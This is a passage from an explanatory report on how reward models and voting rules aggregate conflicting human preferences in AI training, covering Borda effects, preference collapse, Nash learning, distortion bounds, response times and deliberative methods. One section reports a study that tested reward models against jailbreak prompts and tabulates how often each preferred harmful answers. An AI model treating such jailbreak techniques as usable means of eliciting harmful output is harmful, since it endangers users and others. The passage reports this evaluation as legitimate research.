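In training, a language model usually generates the responses that annotators compare, so how often a response like C turns up depends on that model. Suppose C makes up a share *c* of the responses, and annotators compare random pairs. B's average win rate then exceeds A's by 0.5*c* − 0.1, so B ranks above A only if C makes up more than a fifth of the responses. Two companies with identical annotators could therefore train their assistants towards different responses because one company's model produced C more often.

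The Borda count also tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over ones that divide people. Forty annotators rank A last and nobody ranks B last, which is a respectable reason to pick B as a default that everyone has to live with. Halpern and colleagues mention the usual criticism that the rule can reward bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. This seems more serious for a short story than for a reply about abortion. In either case, a developer who wants a compromise should choose the competing responses deliberately, because they affect which response looks like a compromise.

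Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. Suppose the developer adds three paraphrases of B, and people split evenly between B and each paraphrase. A's average win rate stays at 0.6, but B's falls from 0.7 to 0.58 because three of its five comparisons are now ties with its own paraphrases. A now ranks above B, although nobody has changed their mind. Language models produce many paraphrases of their most common answers, so this could easily happen by accident.

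In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that standard fitting has this weakness and proposed giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others. Their method places each response in a space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. A new paraphrase therefore takes weight mostly from the response it copies, and the others keep nearly all of theirs. In the example, if A and C each had a third of the total weight and B and its paraphrases shared the remaining third, B would lead again.

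Procaccia and colleagues tried this on descriptions of Paris written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which also played three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A standard reward model gave romance the highest average score. After the researchers added near-duplicate descriptions, the same method put art first. The weighted version gave about the same scores with and without the duplicates.

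The experiment used simulated annotators and only one prompt, so it shows that the problem can occur in a neural network but not how common it is. The remedy also depends on how the software measures similarity. A measure based on shared words would treat "I will tell your parents" and "I won't tell your parents" as near duplicates, but a teenager would not.

### Taking a majority vote first

Some developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this is common, and it changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many head-to-head votes they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A now gets the highest score.

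This step has therefore changed the winner, although it looks like a way to clean up noisy data. It also discards the size of each majority, so a 51–49 split counts as much as a unanimous vote.

This result assumes that the developer knows what the majority of all annotators would say. The majority of a small panel often differs. If three random annotators judge each pair, most of them will prefer A to B only 65 per cent of the time. A's average win rate rises to 0.65, but B's is still higher at 0.68. With panels of five, A leads by 0.68 to 0.66. So the number of annotators per comparison, which a manager might choose to save money, can decide which reply the assistant learns to give.

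### When the model reverses a unanimous preference

The Borda result assumes that each response can have any score. A real reward model calculates scores from features of the text, so it can't change one score without changing others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a learned weight and add up the results. It proves that standard fitting can make such a model rank one response above another even though every annotator prefers the other. No standard voting rule does this when it can choose any ranking.

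*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a simpler explanation of how this happens, using an example with the following numbers.

| Reply | First feature | Second feature | Score for every annotator | Score after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

Every annotator gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1, so they all prefer Z to Y. Suppose training limits the sum of the squared weights to 1. The best fit then has weights of about 1 on the first feature and 0.06 on the second. These weights separate X clearly from Y and Z, which greatly reduces the penalty on two of the three comparisons. Z and Y are so close together that ranking them correctly would reduce the penalty very little, and the model wrongly ranks Y above Z.

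Such a limit can arise without anyone setting it. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large gap between its scores adds a heavy penalty for each annotator who preferred the lower-scored option, which keeps the weights small.

Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the problem can persist in more flexible models, where the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a simple neural network of any fixed width with bounded parameters. In each case they constructed a set of responses to make the model fail, so the proofs don't show how often a real reward model would fail. They also found that better data can help. If comparisons cover every direction in the feature space equally and all the pairs are equally far apart, a linear model never reverses a unanimous preference, provided at least two annotators weigh the features differently. Real data won't meet these conditions exactly, but developers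 could get closer by giving more weight to rare kinds of comparison.

Taking majority votes first doesn't solve this problem. Ge and colleagues proved that any linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority can still reverse a unanimous preference. They proposed a rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers only the responses that some set of weights could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most head-to-head wins. This rule satisfies the conditions they wanted, but they didn't test it on a real model.

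Real rankings give some idea of the size of the problem. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. Groups of five people had each ranked four statements. The researchers repeatedly sampled 500 of these votes and fitted linear models to them. The standard Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.2 per cent of unanimous preferences and 22.7 per cent of majority preferences. Their method, which penalises the model for each such preference it gets wrong, reversed 0.4 and 1.7 per cent respectively.

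These are large improvements, but they were measured on the same rankings used to fit the models. A model with 768 features can match 2,000 statements closely and still do badly on new ones. Some of the reversed majorities may also reflect the Borda count rather than the linear form, since the two effects can occur together. A developer could run the same check on pairs that weren't used in fitting, starting with those on which all the annotators agreed.

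### How optimisation enlarges small gaps

B leads A by only 0.31 points, but a large β can make that lead decisive, as it did for the 70–30 split over parental alerts. If the original language model was equally likely to give each of the three replies and training reaches the exact optimum, an assistant trained with β = 10 gives B 95 per cent of the time and A less than 5 per cent. If the developer had left C out, A would have led B by 0.41 points, and an assistant trained with the same β would have given A 98 per cent of the time.

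The annotators are the same in both cases, and 60 of them prefer A to B. Changing which responses they compare moved A from almost never appearing to almost always appearing. Someone who inspected only the reward model might have dismissed the gap between A and B as too small to matter.

Halpern and colleagues call the resulting loss of variety "preference collapse". A developer can reduce it with a smaller β, but that also weakens the improvements that annotators agree on, such as fewer factual errors.

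### Lotteries and Nash learning

One alternative is to stop forcing people's preferences into a single set of scores. A maximal lottery assigns each response a probability so that no response or mixture of responses would beat the lottery on average in head-to-head votes. The lottery always picks A in the example, and it always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one.

In Mishra's example, majorities form a cycle: 55 per cent of annotators prefer response 1 to 2, 75 per cent prefer 2 to 3, and 70 per cent prefer 3 to 1. The maximal lottery picks response 1 half of the time, response 2 40 per cent of the time and response 3 10 per cent of the time. On average, its pick gets exactly half of the votes against any single response. Standard training would favour response 2, which has the highest average win rate, although most annotators prefer response 1 to it.

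Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to a language model. Engineers train a preference model that takes two responses together and predicts what share of people would prefer each. Unlike a set of scores, its predictions can form a cycle. Engineers then compare the language model's responses with those from other versions of it, and train it to produce responses that are more likely to be preferred. They aim for an equilibrium, where no other way of responding would be preferred to the model's more than half of the time. They usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, as in RLHF.

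Rémi Munos and colleagues, who introduced the method, used it to train a language model to summarise text. Their best versions beat a model trained with standard RLHF when another language model judged the summaries. This shows that the method works on a real model, but a comparison of summary quality is weak evidence of how it handles people with conflicting values. Halpern and colleagues describe a theoretical advantage in the worst case, but it concerns how strongly people care, which win rates alone don't measure.

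Maximal lotteries have drawbacks as a way to represent a public. If A beats every other response by 51 to 49, the lottery always picks A, so it protects large minorities no more than an ordinary majority vote does. When majority preferences form a cycle, the same question can get different answers. That may be fine for a poem, but it would be much harder to explain to two teenagers in the same situation why the assistant told one's parents and not the other's. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the total probability of picking it or a copy, but adding near-copies can.

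Another option is to keep a single set of scores but change the penalty used to fit them. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) designs penalties that imitate Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that agrees with the most individual comparisons. Both rules choose A in the example. The new penalties level off once one response is clearly ahead, so the model gains little by widening a gap that is already in the right direction.

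It seems doubtful that the penalty meant to imitate Copeland's rule does so. An and colleagues proved that it matches the majority's preference when there are only two responses. But with several responses, their formula gives more weight to larger majorities, while Copeland's rule ignores a majority's size, so the penalty seems closer to a second version of Kemeny's rule. They tested both penalties on synthetic data, so it isn't yet clear how well either would work in a real chatbot.

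### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can also use several reward models instead of one. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that looks for a small set of weighted reward models whose combined choices match the observed splits. In the example, two models reproduce all three splits exactly, which the single model could not do. One ranks A, B, C and has 60 per cent of the weight, and the other ranks B, C, A and has 40 per cent.

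Win rates don't always determine the right set. If annotators split 50–50 on every pair, the public might consist of two camps with opposite rankings, or every possible ranking might be equally common. Knowing which annotator made each choice would help distinguish these cases. Some developers instead train a model for each demographic group, but Orlikowski and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that this works well.

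The developer must then decide how to use the set. The assistant could show several answers, look for a statement that combines them, let each user pick a model, or choose a model at random according to the weights. Random choice would give A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. This preserves the split, but for parental alerts it has the same problem as a lottery.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a related idea on real preference data from Anthropic, in which some annotators had picked the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of choices blends them, because the data doesn't show which instruction each annotator was following. Their model gives each response a range of possible scores, and a wide range is a sign that something hidden affects people's choices.

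The researchers then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Standard, trained on harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
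| Standard, trained on both | 25% | 68% |
| Range of scores, using the average | 32% | 66% |
| Range of scores, using the low end | 13% | 66% |

Using the low end of the range roughly halved the failures compared with the standard model, but lowered performance in judging helpfulness by two points. Using the range's average produced more failures than the standard model, so the range alone didn't help. In a second version of the method, using the low end reduced failures less, to 20 per cent.

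The test covered reward models, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained with one would behave. The disagreement also came from two sets of instructions rather than from people with different values. Using the low end makes sense when a low score means an answer is dangerous, but when it means some people dislike the answer, the method gives those people something close to a veto. In the example, it would probably favour B, because 40 annotators rank A last.

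## Telling how strongly people care

Whether 40 annotators should be able to block a reply they dislike depends partly on how much they dislike it, which a win rate doesn't show. Two publics can produce the same win rate even though reply A would do more good in one and reply B in the other.

### Two publics with the same win rate

In economics, utility is a number that measures how much an option is worth to a person. Suppose the Bradley–Terry formula describes how people choose between replies, with their own utilities in place of a reward model's scores.

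| | Divided public | United public |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer A | 75%, by 1 unit | Everyone, by 0.212 units |
| People who prefer B | 25%, by 4 units | Nobody |
| Win rate of A | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Higher average utility | B, by 0.25 units | A, by 0.212 units |

In the divided public, A's supporters pick A 73.1 per cent of the time and B's supporters pick A 1.8 per cent of the time, which averages to 55.3 per cent across the whole public. A reward model fitted to either public would put A ahead by 0.212 points. Ranking A first maximises welfare, meaning average utility, in the united public but not in the divided one, and collecting more comparisons wouldn't correct the ranking.

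This happens because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as the gap grows. When the gap goes from one unit to four, a person has four times as much at stake, but the chance that they pick their favourite rises only from 73 to 98 per cent. Strong preferences therefore have less influence per unit than weak ones.

Halpern and colleagues explain that the same problem arises whenever the link between utility differences and choice probabilities isn't a straight line. Pooled comparisons then can't determine average welfare. If each unit of utility difference instead added ten percentage points to a 50 per cent chance, A's win rate in the divided public would be 47.5 per cent, and B would correctly win. But a straight line can't hold for large differences, because no probability exceeds 100 per cent.

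People's inconsistency is useful for telling how strongly they care. If everyone always picked their favourite, A would win 75 per cent of comparisons in the divided public whether B's supporters preferred it by four units or by a hundredth of a unit.

### How much welfare a rule can lose

A rule that can't find the best option may still find a good one. Distortion measures how far short the rule can fall. It is the largest possible ratio of the best option's average utility to the average utility of the option the rule picks. A distortion of 1 means the rule always picks the best option, and a distortion of 2 means that some public would get only half the average utility it could have had.

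Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated this for methods of training language models. They put all utilities between 0 and 1 and assumed that each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap between two utilities multiplied by a number η. The higher η is, the more closely choices follow utilities. (They call it β, which is used above for the strength of training.) At η = 5, someone who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3 per cent of the time.

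If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible replies, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$D=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

*D* compares the influence of weak and strong preferences. At η = 5, a tiny preference shifts a person's chance of picking a reply by 1.25 per unit of utility, while the largest possible preference shifts it by only 0.49 per unit. *D* is the ratio of the two, 2.53. It is 1.08 at η = 1 and 5.00 at η = 10, and it doesn't depend on how many people take part.

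The worst case occurs when a minority cares a great deal and the majority slightly prefers the opposite. Suppose just under a fifth of users rely on a screen reader, and only one of 100 replies has a layout it can handle. These users value that reply at 1 and the rest at 0. Everyone else finds the layout slightly annoying, so they value that reply at 0 and the rest at 0.1. If η = 5 and the minority is the right size, votes on every pair of replies split 50–50. No rule can identify the accessible reply from these votes, although its average utility is 0.20 and the others' is 0.08.

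| Method | Free to move away from the original model | Required to stay close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule, with one comparison per person | At least *D* | At least *D* |
| Nash learning | *D* | *D* |
| Standard RLHF | Between about η and *D*² when η is large | Can grow exponentially with η |

Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee because no permitted alternative, including the one with the highest welfare, beats its equilibrium on average. Options that tie in votes can differ in welfare by at most a factor of *D*.

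The exponential losses of standard RLHF arise in an unusual situation. Suppose η = 10 and, out of 10,000 people, 9,998 value replies A, B and C at 0.1, 0 and 1, while the other two value B at 1 and A and C at 0. C beats both A and B almost every time, but because of those two people, B beats C about 2.5 times in 10,000 comparisons and A only about 2.2 times. If nearly all comparisons involve C, B therefore gets a higher score than A. If the original model also almost never produces C, and the penalty for drifting from it stops training from making C common, the trained model favours B over A, although A's average utility is 500 times as high.

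In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced these losses to the mismatch between the replies that people compare and the replies that the original model produces. They studied a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores and found that its distortion grows only in proportion to η, as the best possible rule's does, if the compared replies come from the model that developers are about to train. They also concluded that the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers therefore have a good reason to collect fresh comparisons for each new model instead of reusing old ones.

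Ordinary disagreements may also be much milder than the worst case. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and measured welfare with held-out ratings. The worst distortion for any group averaged 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under their own method, which can serve different groups different coffees.

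Giving each group its own policy can do better than the best single policy. If half of the users value only A and half value only B, any single policy gives an average utility of one half, while giving each group its favourite gives 1. Brodkey and colleagues proved that their method achieves the bound *D* for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. The method does better still for groups whose members mostly share a favourite. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst case is no better than without groups.

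### Who bears the loss

A high average can hide heavy losses for some people. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, estimated each participant's preferences from that person's own choices. They then calculated how much each person would gain or lose with a trained model compared with one that picks randomly between the two options. In one dataset, 2,387 annotators chose between chatbot responses. Standard RLHF left some of them worse off than random choice, and even the model that maximised average welfare left some worse off.

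The researchers then set a minimum level of welfare for everyone. The model met it by giving extra weight to people who would otherwise have fallen below it. This removed the worst losses but lowered average welfare, and a stricter minimum lowered it more. Most of the drop came from protecting a small number of people.

The divided public shows how a floor can block large gains for some people to prevent small losses for others. Compared with tossing a coin between the replies, always giving B means its supporters gain two units each and A's supporters lose half a unit each. Always giving A reverses these gains and losses. If this were the only question, a rule that nobody may do worse than under the coin toss would allow only the coin toss. With many questions, people can lose on some and gain on others, so a floor on each person's total is easier to meet.

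Under the assumptions of Wojtowicz and colleagues, standard RLHF has the same expected effect on welfare as letting a randomly chosen annotator answer each question. In theory, letting random people decide can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a small group with very strong preferences disagrees with a nearly indifferent majority. That pattern generally didn't appear in their four datasets, which also covered kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems. In the kidney and food data, people mostly preferred the same things but differed in how strongly they preferred them.

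However, their estimates of how strongly an annotator cares are based on how consistent the annotator's judgments are. An annotator who reads carefully and always applies the same standard seems to care more than a distracted annotator with the same feelings. A welfare floor based on these estimates could therefore protect the wrong people.

### What more comparisons can reveal

Knowing which kind of person made each choice helps, but it isn't enough to support every measure of welfare. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) divided users into types with different utilities. They showed that anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average utility across types and that, even with better data, comparisons support only measures that add up people's utilities, with or without weights.

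Suppose reply A gives two people utilities of 2 and 2, and reply B gives them 3 and 1. The sums are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities, ranks A, the more equal reply, above B by 4 to 3. Adding 10 to both of the second person's utilities changes none of that person's choices and keeps the sums equal. But the products become 24 for A and 33 for B, so Nash welfare now ranks B higher. Comparisons can't show which set of numbers is right because they never reveal anyone's zero point.

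If every type judges every pair, the developer can recover average utility by keeping only the unanimous results. Suppose each panel of four from the divided public has three people who mildly prefer A and one who strongly prefers B. All four pick A in 0.7 per cent of panels and B in 1.9 per cent. B therefore wins 73 per cent of unanimous panels, which correctly shows that it has the higher average utility. Unanimity for A is rare because it requires the person who strongly prefers B to pick A.

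The drawback is that 97 per cent of the panels go unused. Shirali and colleagues proved that methods which train a language model directly on people's choices, without a reward model, can't use those panels and still be sure of reaching the right answer. Developers can avoid this by training a separate reward model for each type, but that costs more. Collecting a second choice from each person is cheaper and allows an approximate correction.

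Asking people the same question twice helps to tell torn annotators from divided ones, but it still doesn't identify average welfare. If everyone in the divided public answered twice, independently, 70 per cent would give the same answer both times. A third public, in which half the people prefer A by 1.83 units and half prefer B by 1.13, would have the same win rate of 55.3 per cent and the same repeat rate of 70 per cent, yet in this public A has the higher average utility.

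Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that two comparisons per person can identify how the weights people give to a reply's features are distributed across the public. One comparison per person identifies only the average weights. The proof assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features, and that researchers can have people compare many different pairs of replies, differing in any chosen mix of features. A developer could use the distribution to find a reply with high average utility that doesn't leave some people much worse off than others.

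Ge and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the example of the two publics, where one comparison per person couldn't identify the average. Their result uses many pairs of replies instead of one, and it also gives every person's set of weights the same overall length. This lets people care about different things, but nobody can care more than anyone else overall. A developer who uses the method therefore assumes part of the answer to how strongly people care.

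Asking people to pick the best of three replies can also help. Suppose A and A′ are nearly the same, half of the public loves both, and the other half loves B. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But when people choose among all three, B gets half the choices, while an indifferent public would give it a third. Halpern and colleagues report research by Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and others showing that best-of-three questions can identify preferences almost completely, given suitable assumptions about their structure.

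### Response times and ratings

People tend to decide faster when they care more. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists often use to study choices, treats a decision as a running total of evidence that moves randomly but tends to drift towards the option the person prefers. The person chooses an option when the total reaches the boundary on that option's side. A larger utility gap makes the drift faster, so the decision is quicker and more reliable. If everyone has the same boundaries, B's strong supporters in the divided public decide in about half the time A's mild supporters take.

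In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) used response times to estimate average utility from anonymous choices. Their method counts choices of A as positive and choices of B as negative, and gives quick choices more weight than slow ones. They proved that the weighted average approaches the true average difference in utility between A and B as the data grows, even if each person answers only once. If the model is right, distortion falls to 1.

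A test of the method used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The aim was to recover the average of preferences estimated separately for each person. In samples of 5,000 choices, adding response times raised the estimate's match with that average from about 0.994 to 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. That supports the theory, but the estimate without response times was already so accurate that the test doesn't show how much developers would gain from using them.

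The shared boundary is a strong assumption. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) found that people answered faster when the difference in value was larger, but also that groups of participants differed significantly in overall speed. A bored annotator who clicks quickly could therefore appear to care strongly. Long replies also take longer to read, so Echenique and colleagues suggest treating length as a feature. Members of a campaign group could answer quickly on purpose if they knew that fast answers counted more.

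Recording response times would at least take little effort. Standard datasets for training language models don't include them, but *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that researchers can recover them from time stamps even in experiments designed for other purposes.

Developers can also ask people how much they care. Ge and colleagues showed that a single comparison per person is enough to identify the whole distribution if people also say whether their preference is strong or weak. This assumes that everyone has the same threshold for calling a preference strong. Suppose that in the divided public, 75 per cent say A is slightly better and 25 per cent say B is much better. B has the higher average utility only if "much better" is worth more than three times as much as "slightly better", and people's answers don't show whether it is.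 People who know that strong answers carry more weight also have a reason to exaggerate.

### Comparing one person's feelings with another's

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no observation could establish whether one person gets more satisfaction from something than another does. His objection applies to the divided public. Its strong minority picks B 98 per cent of the time, which could be because they care four times as much as A's supporters, or because they care equally but choose more consistently, with an η four times as high. Their choices would be the same in either case, so repeating the question would not reveal which is true. Under the second explanation, A has the higher average utility by half a unit, so the earlier conclusion in favour of B depended on assuming that everyone has the same η.

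One reply is that refusing to compare people's utilities limits how their preferences can be combined. Echenique and colleagues cite a 1977 result by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, which showed that Arrow's impossibility theorem depends on the assumption that utilities show only each person's order of preference. If one person's gain can meaningfully be called larger than another's loss, it becomes possible to add up utilities. This explains why comparisons are useful, but it doesn't answer Robbins, because something useful can still be impossible to measure.

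In 1955, John Harsanyi gave a different argument for adding up utilities. Suppose that each person's preferences between gambles are consistent, as standard decision theory requires, and that society's are too. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. Then society must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues use this theorem to justify their approach, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

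Harsanyi's utilities also come from choices between gambles, such as whether someone would take B for certain over an even chance of A or C. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), which also defends adding up utilities, acknowledges that its utilities are for outcomes that are sure to happen. Most training data has the same limitation, since annotators choose between two replies they can see.

A developer could instead choose a scale for its fairness, without claiming that it measures anyone's feelings. One such scale sets each person's least favourite reply to 0 and their favourite to 1, so that everybody has the same range. In the screen-reader example, this would raise the majority's 0.1 to 1. The accessible reply would still average 0.20, but the average for the others would rise from 0.08 to 0.80. Giving everyone the same range can therefore hide that some people have far more at stake. This kind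 of scale seems more suitable for matters of taste, such as how chatty an assistant should be, than for matters where one side could be seriously harmed.

Using a vote count to choose what does the most good treats everyone's preference as equally strong. A more transparent approach is to report how much stronger the minority's preferences would have to be to change the answer. For example, 70 people might prefer that a chatbot alert parents, while 30 prefer secrecy. Secrecy then has the higher average utility if the 30 care, on average, more than about 2.3 times as much as the 70 (70 ÷ 30). Nobody can measure exactly how much more the 30 care. But if the 70 would be mildly disappointed without alerts, and many of the 30 are teenagers who say they would stop asking for help, it is reasonable to conclude that the ratio is well above 2.3.

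## Collecting a finer signal

Extra comparisons and response times help show how strongly people care, but not why they care, what they would think after hearing other people's arguments, or whether they would prefer a reply nobody offered them. Developers can collect this information too, and sometimes they don't have to choose one answer for everyone.

| Method | What it adds | What it costs | What it leaves unsolved |
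|---|---|---|---|
| Rating criteria for a good reply | Reasons for a preference | More judgments per prompt, and cleaning up what people write | How to weigh conflicting reasons |
| Deliberation | Views people hold after discussing the arguments | Hours or days of each participant's time | Whether everyone else would agree |
| Voting on statements | Options the organisers hadn't thought of | A few minutes per person, and moderation | Which statement a chatbot should follow |
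| Finer rating scales | Degrees of approval | Very little | Whether two people mean the same thing by "agree" |
| Personal settings | Different answers for different people | Information about each user | Behaviour that affects other people |

### Asking people for their criteria

In OpenAI's survey about its Model Spec, participants ranked four replies to each prompt and also judged what a good reply should do. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the results as a dataset in *CoVal*. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10, for something a reply should avoid, to 10, for something it should do. They could also add their own criteria, which no one else rated. The researchers then used language models to filter out unclear or irrelevant entries, leaving 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

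One prompt came from an imaginary manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and asked how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The criteria show that participants wanted a warning about the legal risks and no endorsement of the stereotype, while a ranking would show only which reply they liked best. Participants also gave positive average ratings to two criteria that a reply can hardly meet at once, stating a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral tone that doesn't scold.

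The full version of CoVal keeps such conflicts, with about 15 criteria per prompt. For the pruned version, the researchers reworded every criterion as something to do, merged duplicates and kept up to four highly rated criteria that were compatible with each other. In the hiring example, the pruned list keeps the legal warning, the challenge to stereotypes, the business case for women in leadership and a rule against encouraging men-only job adverts. It drops the moral objection and the neutral tone. On a prompt about polygyny in rural Senegal, the pruned list omits both a criterion asking for relevant Islamic context and one ruling out religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Pruning makes the list easier to use, but in these examples it removes the disagreement a developer would most need to resolve.

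Averaging can hide a disagreement even before pruning. If half the participants rate "take a clear position" at 10 and the other half at −10, the average is zero, the same as for a criterion that nobody cares about. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 9 therefore has a weight of 9, nearly as much as the weight of 10 for a criterion that sixteen people rated 5 on average.

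### Why CoVal predicts a crowd better than a person

Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on 982 people, of whom 297 were new to the project. Each person saw up to 20 prompts from a set of 140 and ranked three replies to each. One reply was the favourite from the original survey, another was rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and the third was rewritten only for general helpfulness and clarity. The researchers scored each reply by the criteria it met. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply in a pair a little over 60 per cent of the time. But when the researchers averaged everybody's rankings into one order per prompt, scores from the full version of the criteria matched that order on 75 per cent of pairs, and scores from the pruned version matched it on 76 per cent.

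The figures differ because people disagree. Suppose people split 70–30 on every pair. Someone who always picked the majority's choice would match an individual's choice only 70 per cent of the time. If the scores match the majority on 75 per cent of pairs, they match an individual on 60 per cent (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). Real splits vary from pair to pair, but this case comes close to the study's results. In the same case, two people picked at random would agree on only 58 per cent of pairs, so 60 per cent is a respectable score.

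A developer choosing one default for everyone could reasonably cite the 75 per cent, but it would be misleading to cite it as evidence that the criteria capture what three-quarters of users want.

The 75 per cent may also depend on the replies in the test. On the four original replies, the full version matched the crowd on 61 per cent of pairs and the pruned version on 58 per cent, even though the people who ranked those replies had also supplied the criteria. The two sets of replies differed in several ways, so the results aren't directly comparable. People may have liked the rewrites better. If the crowd always preferred both rewrites to the original, a score that detected only this preference would match two of the three pairs, and the third half the time by luck, or 83 per cent overall.

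CoVal's clearest advantage is that people can dispute its individual criteria. One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The pruned criteria included affirming that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. Someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't take that position can delete the criterion and check whether the same model still scores highest, which isn't possible with a ranking. Training a model on the scores would be riskier, because the model could learn to write long replies that meet every criterion.

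### Giving people time to think

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what a public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the method, organisers poll a random, representative sample and give the participants balanced reading material. The participants then discuss the issue in small groups, question competing experts and take the poll again.

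In October 2023 Meta held a forum about chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024). Among the 393 Americans, the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent, NBC News reported in *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*. Many more people may have changed their minds than this net change suggests, because the share would also have risen by 4.6 points if 20 per cent had become positive and 15.4 per cent had stopped being positive.

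Some of the change in people's answers might have happened without deliberation, because of the news or because they answered the same questions twice. A control group helps to separate these effects from the effect of deliberation. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll about the proposals in Colorado's AI law. The poll compared 202 participants from across the United States with a control group of 273.

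Deliberation can also produce conditional answers that a yes-or-no poll would miss. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports on a November 2025 forum about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. The forum included 503 people in the United States and India and was run with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft. Participants were wary of agents that handle medical or financial matters, but more open to them if the user had to approve the final action. Similarly, many people might accept parental alerts if a human reviewer approved each one first.

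The effect of deliberation varies between questions. In one test in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), the spread of opinion fell by a quarter on one statement and by 5 per cent on another.

### Using AI to run the discussion

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the Habermas Machine, which shortens deliberation by using AI as a mediator. Members of a small group each write a short opinion. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the statements that the group sees. The members vote, criticise the winner and vote on revised versions. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

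The original study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had 5,734 participants. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, people preferred the AI's statements to human mediators' in 56 per cent of cases. Discussion through the AI reduced disagreement, while discussion without a mediator did not. Both results held in a citizens' assembly whose members reflected the UK's demographics.

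But a statement can win wide support by avoiding the dispute. Nearly everyone might endorse "the assistant should protect teenagers and respect their privacy", which leaves open whether it should alert a parent. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by a critic named Volpe that making consensus the goal may conflict with deliberation itself. Tessler and colleagues also report that the system at first gave majority and minority opinions proportionate weight, but gave minority views more than that after the critiques. Some people would welcome this as protection for minorities, but the organisers should choose it deliberately.

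*Habermolt* (2026) points out that even with faster mediation, participants still have to read, write and come back, and it explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. So far there is good reason to be cautious. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared AI agents, built from real respondents' survey records, with a 2017 deliberative poll about two unfinished nuclear reactors in South Korea. Among the real participants who chose a side, support for resuming construction rose from 57.0 to 59.2 per cent. In one set of simulations it fell from 69.5 to 45.0 per cent. It fell almost as far, to 47.6 per cent, when the agents didn't receive each other's messages, so the debate didn't cause most of the drop.

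### Whether the participants still speak for the public

A representative sample is no longer typical of the public after its members have spent a weekend studying an issue. Suppose 40 per cent of them favour parental alerts before the weekend and 60 per cent favour them afterwards. A company could say that people tend to support alerts once they have considered the arguments, but not that most of its users support them. Most families who receive an alert will never have heard those arguments.

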